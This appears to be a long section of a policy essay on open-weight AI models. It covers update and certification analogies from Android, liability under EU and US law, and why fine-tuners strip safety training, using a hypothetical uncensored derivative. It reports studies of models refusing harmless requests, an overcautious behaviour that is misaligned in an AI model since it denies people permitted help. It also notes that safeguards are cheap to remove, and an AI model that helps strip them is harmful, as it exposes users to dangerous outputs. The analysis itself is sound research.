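### Google's attempts to speed up updates

Android's monthly security bulletins began in August 2015. A phone's settings show the date of the latest bulletin whose fixes it has, so a reviewer can see how far behind the manufacturer is. This made slow manufacturers easier to spot but didn't obviously make them faster. Jones and colleagues found that the delay stayed about the same for the next four years.

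Google then changed the software itself. Project Treble, which arrived with Android 8 in 2017, separates Google's code from the code written for a particular phone's chips, so manufacturers can update one without reworking the other. Jones and colleagues found that phones with Treble got security updates seven days sooner on average, but still waited 19 days.

Project Mainline, introduced with Android 10, lets Google update some parts of Android through the Play Store's services, without waiting for manufacturers or carriers. It covered 25 components when Acar and colleagues wrote. Updates to the rest of the system still depend on the manufacturer, and a fork without Google's services doesn't get the Mainline updates.

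Some manufacturers have become much faster at releasing security updates. Xiaomi took 163 days to release the December 2018 update but averaged 25 days in 2023. Google's changes may have helped, though Xiaomi could also have assigned more people to the work. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended the records to 2024 and still found notable differences between manufacturers.

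Google has also taken over more of the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. Newer phones must use a kernel that Google builds, and manufacturers add their own drivers, the programs that control individual chips. Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Doom of Device Drivers*, examined 131 recent devices from seven brands. In December 2024, 59.1% of them had highly critical driver flaws for which a fix already existed. Manufacturers mostly dealt with such flaws by releasing new phones rather than updating old ones. Google could standardise the kernel but still relied on other companies to maintain the drivers.

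### Play Protect certification

Google certifies devices under the name Play Protect. According to Google's *Play Protect Certified Android devices*, a certified device has passed hundreds of security tests, has recent updates and comes without preinstalled malware. Buyers can look for a logo, and Google can refer to the certification after an incident. When researchers described Keenadu, another kind of preinstalled malware, in February 2026, Google told Android Authority (2026) that Play Protect blocked known versions and that people should check that their devices were certified.

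This advice depends on the certificate being reliable. In May 2023 researchers at the digital rights group EFF switched on a Dragon Touch children's tablet and found traces of known malware. The malware's control servers had already gone offline, so it may have been a harmless leftover from sloppy manufacturing. The brand stayed on Google's certified list until October 2024. EFF needed more than 25 hours to assess the tablet, which helps explain why bad devices can get past a certifier that has thousands of models to check.

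The Keenadu malware could turn out to be a more serious failure than BadBox. Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* (2026) reports it on more than 500 devices across nearly 50 models, mostly cheap ones. The security company Kaspersky concluded that someone had inserted it while the phones' software was being built. Sophos names eight manufacturers but doesn't report how many of the infected models Google had certified. If many were, the certification logo would have falsely reassured their buyers, and Google would deserve more of the blame than it does for BadBox.

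### The European antitrust case

Google used its app store to control which versions of Android manufacturers could sell. From at least 2011, a manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, in which it promised not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved, even if the device had no Google apps. A company that sold certified phones could not, for example, also sell a tablet running Fire OS.

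In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominant position through these agreements and other restrictions, and fined it €4.34 billion. The Commission accepted that Google could set compatibility rules for devices that carried its apps, and objected only to the rules for devices that didn't.

Amazon asked other manufacturers to make devices that ran Fire OS. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon they were worried about breaching their agreements with Google. Google argued that Fire OS failed for several reasons, including its lack of the Play Store. The General Court, the EU's lower court, replied in 2022 that those reasons weren't independent of Google's commercial policy. The courts also counted the failure of Aliyun OS as evidence that Google had shut out rival forks. Alibaba, which developed Aliyun OS, now publishes Qwen, so it is in Google's position as the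 original developer.

Google said it needed the agreements to protect its reputation, because people might confuse incompatible forks with real Android devices. The General Court thought Google could instead have used trademarks to keep the names "Google" and "Android" off those devices, and noted that Google had offered no detailed evidence that this wouldn't work. Google also complained that others would profit from its technology, and the court answered that this was inherent in Google's choice to publish the code. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights.

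The General Court cut the fine to €4.125 billion because it rejected a separate part of the Commission's case. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026, according to *Google Android* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The appeal covered only points of law, so the higher court did not decide for itself whether trademarks would have been enough.

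BadBox suggests that owning the Android trademark can't keep the name out of news stories about harmful devices, since journalists will describe a device as Android if it runs Android. The anti-fragmentation agreements wouldn't have prevented BadBox either, because they bound only companies that wanted the Play Store. They worked against Amazon, which had its own reputation to protect, but the factories most likely to embarrass Google make uncertified boxes and have no reason to sign.

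### What an AI developer could copy

Northlake could register "Heron" as a trademark and reserve it for derivatives that pass a safety test. Llama 4's licence, by contrast, requires the name on every distributed derivative, tested or not. Reserving the name would at least stop Heron-Velvet from looking like an official product. But Mara could rename it Velvet and truthfully say she built it from Heron, and a reporter would probably also mention the connection after an incident.

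A certificate could also work, because a public list of tested derivatives would let careful fine-tuners stand out instead of sharing a reputation with careless ones. A bank might use only models on the list. Northlake would have to certify exact files, because a repackager's smaller copy may behave differently from the model that passed. Mara wouldn't apply, since she removed the refusals on purpose and her users prefer the model without them.

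The Play Store would be much harder to copy. Phone makers submit to Google's tests because they would lose access to the store if they didn't, whereas anyone who downloads Heron already has a complete working model. Northlake could offer certified fine-tuners technical help, discounted hosting or early access to Heron 2. This might appeal to a company like Harvey, which has customers to reassure, but Mara doesn't need any of it.

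The European case suggests that if one of Northlake's services became as indispensable as the Play Store, Northlake could probably still require safety tests for derivatives that used the service. It would run a serious legal risk if it also forbade the same fine-tuners to publish untested models elsewhere. The EU's rule applies only to dominant companies, and no developer of open-weight models is as dominant as Google yet.

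Because Northlake can't update downloaded weights, any flaw it repairs in Heron stays in Heron-Velvet until Mara repeats her fine-tuning on the new version. Northlake also can't easily separate its own work from hers, the way Treble does for phones, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that contain Heron's safety training. An adapter is a separate file, but it is trained for one version of Heron and may not work properly with another.

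A monthly bulletin of known weaknesses, like Android's, would be cheap to produce, and app makers could use it to check whether their version of Heron was out of date. But Android's bulletins come with fixes. Announcing a weakness in Heron's safeguards without a fix would mostly help people who wanted to remove the safeguards.

Google's example might weaken Northlake's incentive to make Heron's safeguards harder to remove. Google includes its malware scanner with its licensed apps but not in Android's free code. After BadBox, Google could say that the infected devices lacked its protections, which was true partly because it doesn't give those protections away. Northlake could likewise put its best filters in its paid service, certify a few derivatives and disclaim responsibility for the rest. If the public accepted this, Northlake would be blamed less for a model like Heron-Velvet and would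 gain less from a safeguard that Mara couldn't remove.

Google publishes its security fixes in the free code, where anyone can use them, because its own phones and its partners' phones run on that code. Northlake has the same reason to repair flaws that affect its own customers, but that reason doesn't extend to investing in tamper resistance.

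## Does the law restore the responsibility that reputation lets go?

After an incident, Northlake can tell reporters that someone else removed Heron's safeguards, and many readers will believe it. But a judge can order Northlake to hand over its test results, and can make it pay even if the public has never heard of the company. Legal liability could give developers a reason to be careful that public blame doesn't. In practice, when a small fine-tune causes harm, European and American law mostly hold the business closest to the user responsible. Whether the original developer must pay too is largely untested.

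### Why liability could work where blame fails

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that a company took too little care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful.

A developer with a small share of the blame can still have to pay most of the damages. Suppose Lull's bad medical advice injures a user, and a court sets the damages at €2 million. If Lull's maker and Northlake are both liable under European product law, the user can collect the whole sum from either. Lull's maker has only €100,000, so Northlake pays the other €1.9 million, even if it was only a fifth at fault.

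Negligence law also treats careful developers better than careless ones, which the public may not do. In the earlier calculation, that difference in treatment was worth more to Northlake than the incidents a weak safeguard prevented. A court can read internal emails and hear from experts, so a press release about safety is less likely to fool it. But lawsuits take years, and Lull's user first has to discover that Northlake exists.

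### When someone else has changed the product

To win a negligence case against Northlake, the user would have to show that stronger safeguards would have prevented his injury. Northlake could reply that Mara would have removed those too, or built on a rival's model instead. American courts also often ask whether a defendant should have foreseen what a third party did. Northlake would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen Mara's changes, since it published the weights for people to fine-tune, and researchers had shown for years how easily fine-tuning removes refusals.

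However, a manufacturer isn't always liable for a modification it could foresee. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, however foreseeable the alteration was. The same reasoning would protect Northlake, because Mara destroyed a safety feature that Heron came with.

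The court later limited this protection. In a 1986 case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard, it let the claim proceed because a jury might find that the manufacturer had meant people to use the forklift without the guard. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder, it held that a manufacturer might have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard, even if it wasn't liable for the design. Northlake clearly meant people to modify Heron, though not necessarily to remove its refusals, and it could include a one-sentence warning in the model card. Some other states protect manufacturers less when an alteration was foreseeable.

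### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Publishing the weights for free can count as putting the model on the market. Providers must document the model for regulators and app makers, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

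Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. The European Commission (2025) set out the conditions in its July guidelines. The weights must be public, and the licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. A developer can require credit and ban particularly dangerous uses, but it loses the exemption if it requires very large companies to get a separate licence. Llama 4's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so Meta doesn't seem to qualify.

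The exemption has little effect on safety, because the duties it removes are mostly paperwork. The Act's safety duties for general-purpose models apply only to models with "systemic risk", which get no open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

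A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that, for open weights, the code concentrates on safeguards before release. Companies that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. This is the closest EU rules come to requiring tamper resistance, but the code sets no numerical standard. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways.

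The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* gives the maximum as 3% of turnover or €15 million. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks fail.

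### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

The AI Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become its provider. Under the guidelines, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

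The European Commission argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change a model's systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effect of smaller ones, such as using little compute to remove the safety training, though the Commission's guidelines don't draw that conclusion.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because removing safeguards takes very little of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the compute threshold and presents this as support for innovation. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and it may change its approach as the technology develops.

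### The new product liability rules

Fines don't compensate victims, so Lull's user needs a different law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and national governments have until then to write it into their own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

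The directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but in a technically complex case, showing that this is likely can be enough. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures someone but not if it loses their money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Invasions of privacy aren't covered on their own either, so the victim of a fake nude image might have to seek compensation under another law.

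### Heron-Velvet under EU law

Suppose Heron has 100 billion parameters and Northlake trained it on 50 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that Heron has systemic risk. Mara fine-tunes it on 5,000 stories of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times, which comes to 30 million tokens, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. She would need more than 500,000 times as many operations to reach a third of Heron's total, so she doesn't become a provider, and nobody is clearly the provider of Heron-Velvet. Northlake must still reduce Heron's systemic risks, but those rules concern large-scale harm, not bad medical advice to one man.

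In 2027 Lull tells a user to stop taking his heart medicine, and he ends up in hospital. Heron would have told him to ask a doctor. The user's easiest claim is against Lull's maker, which sold the app under its own name and is responsible for defects in the free components it used.

Mara may be harder to sue, even though she removed the refusals. According to a European Parliament summary, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and Mara gives her model away as a hobby. The user could still try to sue her for negligence under national law, though she may have little money.

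Northlake might claim the same exclusion. Putting open-source software on a public repository doesn't count as marketing a product unless the developer does it commercially. A company that uses free weights to attract customers to its cloud service may well be acting commercially, whereas a non-profit like EleutherAI probably isn't.

If the directive does apply, Northlake would argue that Heron was safe when it left the company and that Mara made it defective. The user could reply that Heron was defective from the start because its safeguards were too easy to remove. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product doesn't shrink because a third party exploited the defect. But the user would first have to convince the court that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that survive retraining, which is difficult if no developer can yet provide them.

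Northlake's licence could also count against it. A manufacturer keeps legal control of a product if it authorises or consents to someone else's modification, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify. If a court applied the rule literally, Northlake could be liable for defects that Mara introduced. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A court might similarly hesitate to treat a general permission to modify as approval of every derivative.

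Where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it raises or alters the risk and the manufacturer had not foreseen it in its initial risk assessment. If Northlake's assessment says that people will remove Heron's refusals, Mara's change may not count as substantial, and more of the responsibility could stay with Northlake. Northlake's lawyers might therefore prefer a vaguer assessment, although the AI Act requires a proper one for a model with systemic risk.

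The new rules don't cover open models published before 9 December. A substantially modified version published later can count as a new product, but the obvious defendant would be whoever modified or sold it.

### American law and the original developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest of these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. The act doesn't give injured people a new right to sue, and it doesn't make a developer liable for modified versions that others make of its model. But a developer's published promises could become evidence in a negligence case if it broke them.

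Another California law, which took effect at the same time, helps victims more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers Northlake, Mara and Lull's maker. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault, so Northlake could blame Mara.

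Most current lawsuits concern companies that run their own models. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes mounting litigation over self-harm by ChatGPT users. Telecompaper's *California sues OpenAI over dangerous AI models* reports that the state has also sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was completely predictable. If California wins, the case could help define what an AI developer should foresee, but it doesn't involve a fine-tuner whom OpenAI could blame.

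The closest case to Northlake's is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the 2024 lawsuit over the death of the 14-year-old who used Character.AI. His mother also sued Google, where the app's founders had developed similar technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims against both companies, including a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. The families and companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

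The case shows that an American court may consider a claim against a company further up the supply chain. But under the usual American rule, the maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product. The mother alleged that Google had taken such a part. Northlake has never spoken to Lull's maker, so a claimant would probably have to prove that Heron itself was defective. No court seems to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for harm done by a version that someone else modified.

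### Who should be liable?

One approach is to assign liability according to who had control. Lull's maker could have added a filter or switched the app off, while Northlake could do neither. This seems fair to Northlake, but it would also reward the company for giving up control. Northlake would be liable if it ran Heron on its own servers, but it could avoid liability by publishing the weights.

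Lawmakers could instead impose duties on fine-tuners, such as testing a modified model for dangerous capabilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that fine-tuners are numerous and varied, and may know too little about the original model to find its risks. It recommends voluntary guidance for everyone and rules that make original developers reduce the risks of modification. Fine-tuners would face targeted duties only if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. In Mara's case, a duty to test would achieve little unless someone enforced it, because she removed the refusals on purpose.

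Liability could also fall on businesses that distribute derivatives for money, including app makers and paid hosting services. Unlike Mara, they can buy insurance and raise their prices to cover it. They would also have a reason to choose base models with durable safeguards, which could put pressure on Northlake to provide them. But a company as small as Lull's maker might just take the risk and go bankrupt if somebody sued.

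US senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Would upstream liability end open release?

California came close to making original developers responsible for derivatives of their models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the models nor their derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A fine-tuner would have taken over this duty only if the modification cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer would thus have remained responsible for a small fine-tune, whereas under the EU guidelines there may be no one responsible for it.

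Opponents argued that the bill would damage open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that developers can't predict every use of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

The economic objection is serious. Northlake earns nothing from Heron-Velvet, so it can't charge for the risk as an ordinary manufacturer would. Even a small expected cost for each of thousands of derivatives might lead Northlake to stop publishing weights. Gomes adds that restrictions could push people towards suppliers outside Western regulation, and would hurt countries that can't afford to train their own models. There is some evidence that developers retreat from legal risk. Meta's terms for Llama 4 don't license its multimodal models to people or companies based in the EU.

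But the original developer's liability need not cover every modified model or every kind of harm. SB 1047 covered only catastrophes and required reasonable care, not perfect safety. Özcan and colleagues propose basing how openly each model is released on its demonstrated safety, which would leave weaker models freely available. Williams and colleagues accept that rules for original developers could make them too restrictive, but still expect such rules to be necessary. Developers have kept publishing very large models since the EU's safety duties began in August 2025, although the Commission couldn't fine them for the first year.

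### What the original developer can expect to pay

Compensation claims alone are unlikely to make tamper resistance worth its cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious injury leads to $3 million in damages, a Heron derivative has a 10% chance of causing one each year, and a court would make Northlake pay the full amount 20% of the time. The expected cost is $60,000 a year, compared with $2 million for the safeguard in the earlier calculation. Even if the safeguard worked perfectly, Northlake would need to expect more than thirty times as many injuries before damages alone justified it.

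European fines could matter much more. If Northlake had a turnover of $5 billion, its maximum fine would be $150 million, so cutting the yearly chance of that fine by two percentage points would save it an expected $3 million a year. This applies only to models with systemic risk, and only if the Commission treats easily removed safeguards as a breach.

Current law therefore raises the original developer's expected cost slightly for most models, and perhaps substantially for the largest ones in Europe. For a small fine-tune of an ordinary model, the law mostly shifts responsibility downstream, as reputation does, though more reliably to Lull's maker than to Mara.

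The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A court may therefore decide before any legislature does whether an open licence counts as consent to what Mara did, which is the most important question for Northlake.

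## Do people who build on open models reward or punish safety training?

Mara removed Heron's refusals because they got in the way of her romantic fiction. If many fine-tuners find refusals a hindrance too, Northlake has a commercial reason to give its next model less safety training, whatever a court might make it pay later. But a bank choosing a model for customer service may want those refusals, and it is more likely than Mara to become a paying customer.

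### Refusing harmless requests

A safety-trained model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates this over-refusal with the question "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 such prompts from the XSTest test and 962 from OR-Bench. An AI model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of prompts that get either kind of refusal. Because the prompts are deliberately tricky, a model that refuses 10% of them will refuse a far smaller share of everyday requests.

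In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models for over-refusal and for harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response). The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
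| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused four in ten harmless prompts and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. A developer can therefore reduce over-refusal without necessarily making its model more dangerous. These models are a few generations old, but complaints about them have shaped what developers do now.

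Some of the refusals were offensive as well as unhelpful. When a prompt said the writer was proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to respond in case the answer seemed discriminatory. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

### Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, users shared examples of its refusals, including one to explain how to kill a process on Linux. Meta had already reported the problem in the paper that accompanied the model. A version with more safety training wouldn't give a recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack. Adding safety examples to the training had raised false refusals from 15% to 27% on a set of borderline prompts, though they remained very rare on ordinary ones.

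Fine-tuners soon published versions of Llama 2 without the refusals, and Meta changed its training too. It said that Llama 3, released in April 2024, had substantially fewer false refusals. A year later it said that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on contested political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. But Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal on prompts about social groups rose from 6.62% for the smallest Llama 2 to 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B. Meta may have fixed other kinds of refusal, such as the ones about Linux.

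Meta also began publishing Llama Guard, a separate filter that app makers can run alongside the main model. This sensibly lets a school use a strict filter and a crime novelist use none, but it also lets Lull's maker leave the filter out.

Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the model drew people badly. Users also complained that it no longer imitated particular artists well, which probably had more to do with a new component for interpreting prompts than with the filter. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter, and said it had listened to its users.

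Even so, few people built on version 2, as the Civitai counts showed, and most of those who abandoned it were not making pornography. Some must have disliked its pictures, and others may have stayed with version 1 because everyone else did.

The argument returned in June 2024, when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced mangled bodies when asked for a person lying on grass. Many users blamed the filtering, although they couldn't check whether it was the cause. Stability AI conceded that the model had disappointed people and released an improved version that October.

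### Refusals in current models

Current open-weight models rarely refuse ordinary requests. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection tested 13 of them on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Refusal rates ranged from 1.7% for two DeepSeek models to 4.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those refusals were probably justified, because the collection still contains harmful requests.

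Refusal rates are higher on sensitive subjects. Reflection also wrote its own test covering 15 kinds of harm, including fraud, weapons and self-harm. Its model Beam answered 87.7% of the clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of the grey-area requests where a careful answer was appropriate. A nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses might find Beam frustrating.

Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests in the same test, and Reflection advertises this in the opening summary of its report. Reflection designed the test, so a rival's test might rank the models differently. But the company would be unlikely to advertise refusals if it thought its customers disliked them.

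Safety training may also annoy users less when the model is larger. Reflection gave the same safety training to a model with 100 billion parameters and to one with 501 billion. The larger one refused harmless requests about half as often, but was slightly worse at refusing harmful ones. If this holds for other developers, they may be able to keep most refusals of harmful requests while receiving fewer complaints.

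### How many uncensored models are there?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is a study of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names, tags or model cards suggested that someone had weakened a model's safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that were modified only to tell better stories.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the unmodified models complied at least partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Sokhansanj chose only modified models that looked uncensored, so the 80.0% figure doesn't describe all 8,608.

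Some of the requests were unsafe only because Chinese regulations restrict them, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Others were plainly dangerous, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Compliance in the category that included the phishing request rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, so political speech doesn't explain all of the overall gap.

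*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and separately counted 8,164 compressed copies. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after someone released a tool that automated making them. This shows that uncensored models became easier to make, but not that more people wanted them.

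Downloads are a better sign of demand, and they suggest it is modest. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, while a single official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Five of the 1,303 accounts that published the modified models drew 60.6% of the downloads. (The study's abstract says "the top 5%", but its results show that this means five accounts.) Such concentration is normal for Hugging Face, where 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

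Nobody can convert downloads into a number of users. A programmer who rents a fresh computer every morning may download the same model each time and add hundreds of downloads to the count, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face doesn't count copies shared elsewhere or publish how many different people download a model.

### Why people make and use them

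Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, explained why he makes such models in a 2023 blog post. He wrote that novels need villains who do terrible things, and that safety training makes them harder to write. He also defended erotic role-play and curiosity about dangerous subjects. He objected that most models reflect the values of American popular culture, and thought other cultures and political groups should have their own models. He also argued that a model running on his own computer should do what he tells it.

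Mara would agree with most of this. None of Hartford's reasons requires a model that helps people commit crimes, but it is hard to satisfy them all without producing one, because some owners are fraudsters and a model that obeys its owner in everything will obey them too.

The applications people build show a similar mixture. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous in purpose. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. A criminal could rob a company's staff with the same convincing phishing email that a security tester may need to test them.

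For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people living in the United States who fine-tune image models, 17 of them as a hobby alongside full-time jobs. Several wanted to fill gaps in the base model, such as its failure to draw Korean dress correctly, which has nothing to do with safety training. When one creator asked Stable Diffusion XL for a hanbok, a traditional Korean costume, he got either something unrelated or a Japanese kimono, so he trained his own model on pictures of hanbok.

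Another creator said that people keep making sexually offensive models because audiences want them and "ethics are boring". But 12 of the 19 thought that model hubs should firmly prohibit models capable of serious harm. One tested other people's models with prompts to find a safer one to build on, and another did similar checks because she worried that a harmful model might affect what her own audience saw. So some fine-tuners prefer a safer base model, even though they don't have a reputation to protect as a bank does.

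These interviews can't represent the people who uncensor language models. People may also present themselves as more responsible when talking to researchers, and Kang and colleagues noticed signs of this in their practice interviews.

### Removing Chinese political censorship

Chinese regulations require AI services to respect the state's political values, and models from Chinese developers often avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions on such subjects. Perplexity said it couldn't make full use of R1 without fixing the censorship, and had worked with experts to identify about 300 censored topics. In one of its examples, the original model avoided a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price.

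Microsoft went further that April with MAI-DS-R1, another derivative of R1. It answered the political questions too, but Microsoft also trained it to produce less harmful content than R1. Microsoft evidently saw these changes as compatible, since its customers would find the political refusals absurd but would expect the model to refuse harmful requests.

These derivatives are useful to DeepSeek. Because it has to satisfy Chinese regulators, it can't easily publish an official model that speaks freely about Taiwan, but Perplexity and Microsoft can publish modified versions that do, which gives DeepSeek's work a wider audience. If a derivative caused a scandal in Beijing, DeepSeek could truthfully say that an American company had made the changes.

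### What businesses and cloud hosts want

Companies that sell access to models mostly avoid uncensored ones. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many providers.

This is good evidence of what hosts are willing to offer, but weaker evidence of what customers want. Many uncensored models are small enough to run at home, and someone who wants erotic fiction may prefer that privacy to sending conversations through a company's servers. Hosts may also turn away customers who are willing to pay, to protect their reputation and payment arrangements.

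At least one company sells to people who want models that don't refuse requests. Venice.ai commissioned Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored model based on a Mistral model, and reported that the new model refused 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that used this model or Venice's service. Venice also offers mainstream models such as Gemini, so it doesn't depend entirely on those customers.

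Businesses that serve the public usually need some safeguards, though not necessarily in the weights. Hartford's model cards have advised anyone offering Dolphin as a service to add their own safeguards first. He has also argued that giving every customer the same safety training serves businesses badly. A company that publishes crime novels and one that runs a homework app could start from the same uncensored model and each write its own rules. This works if they are competent and careful, but a business without a safety team would be better off with a model that already refuses the worst requests.

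Qwen's popularity suggests that builders like models that refuse little, but it is hard to know how much this matters to them. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) puts Hugging Face's latest count of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Qwen 2.5 refused harmless requests much less often than Llama 3, and Qwen has since overtaken Llama. But Alibaba also publishes models in many sizes and releases new ones often, and people may have chosen Qwen for those reasons without noticing how often it refuses.

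### Do uncensored derivatives take the pressure off developers?

Northlake might be glad that Heron-Velvet exists. Mara and her readers get what they want from it, so they have no reason to demand that Northlake loosen Heron. Northlake can keep the official model strict enough for a bank to use and still count Heron-Velvet among its derivatives. But if thousands of people removed Heron's refusals, Northlake might conclude that safety training was driving users away.

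A rough comparison of Llama and Qwen suggests that strict models get uncensored more often. In 10a Labs' data, the two families each account for about 30% of uncensored repositories, or roughly 3,700 each. But Hugging Face's August 2026 figures imply about 151,000 Qwen derivatives and 32,000 Llama derivatives. By that measure, about 11% of Llama derivatives were uncensored, compared with 2.5% for Qwen.

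The two sets of figures come from different months and methods, so the true ratio could be quite different. Hobbyists who write stories also adopted Llama early, and they might have uncensored any model that was popular at the time. 10a Labs thinks that people uncensor Qwen mainly because so many people already use it.

Meta's response to the Llama 2 complaints helps to separate the two effects. Uncensored versions were available almost immediately, but Meta still worked on reducing false refusals. Over-refusal most hurts people who keep the official model. For example, a business that wants safeguards has no use for Heron-Velvet, but its customers may still ask how to kill a computer process. Meta was also building its own assistant on Llama and would have wanted it to answer harmless questions.

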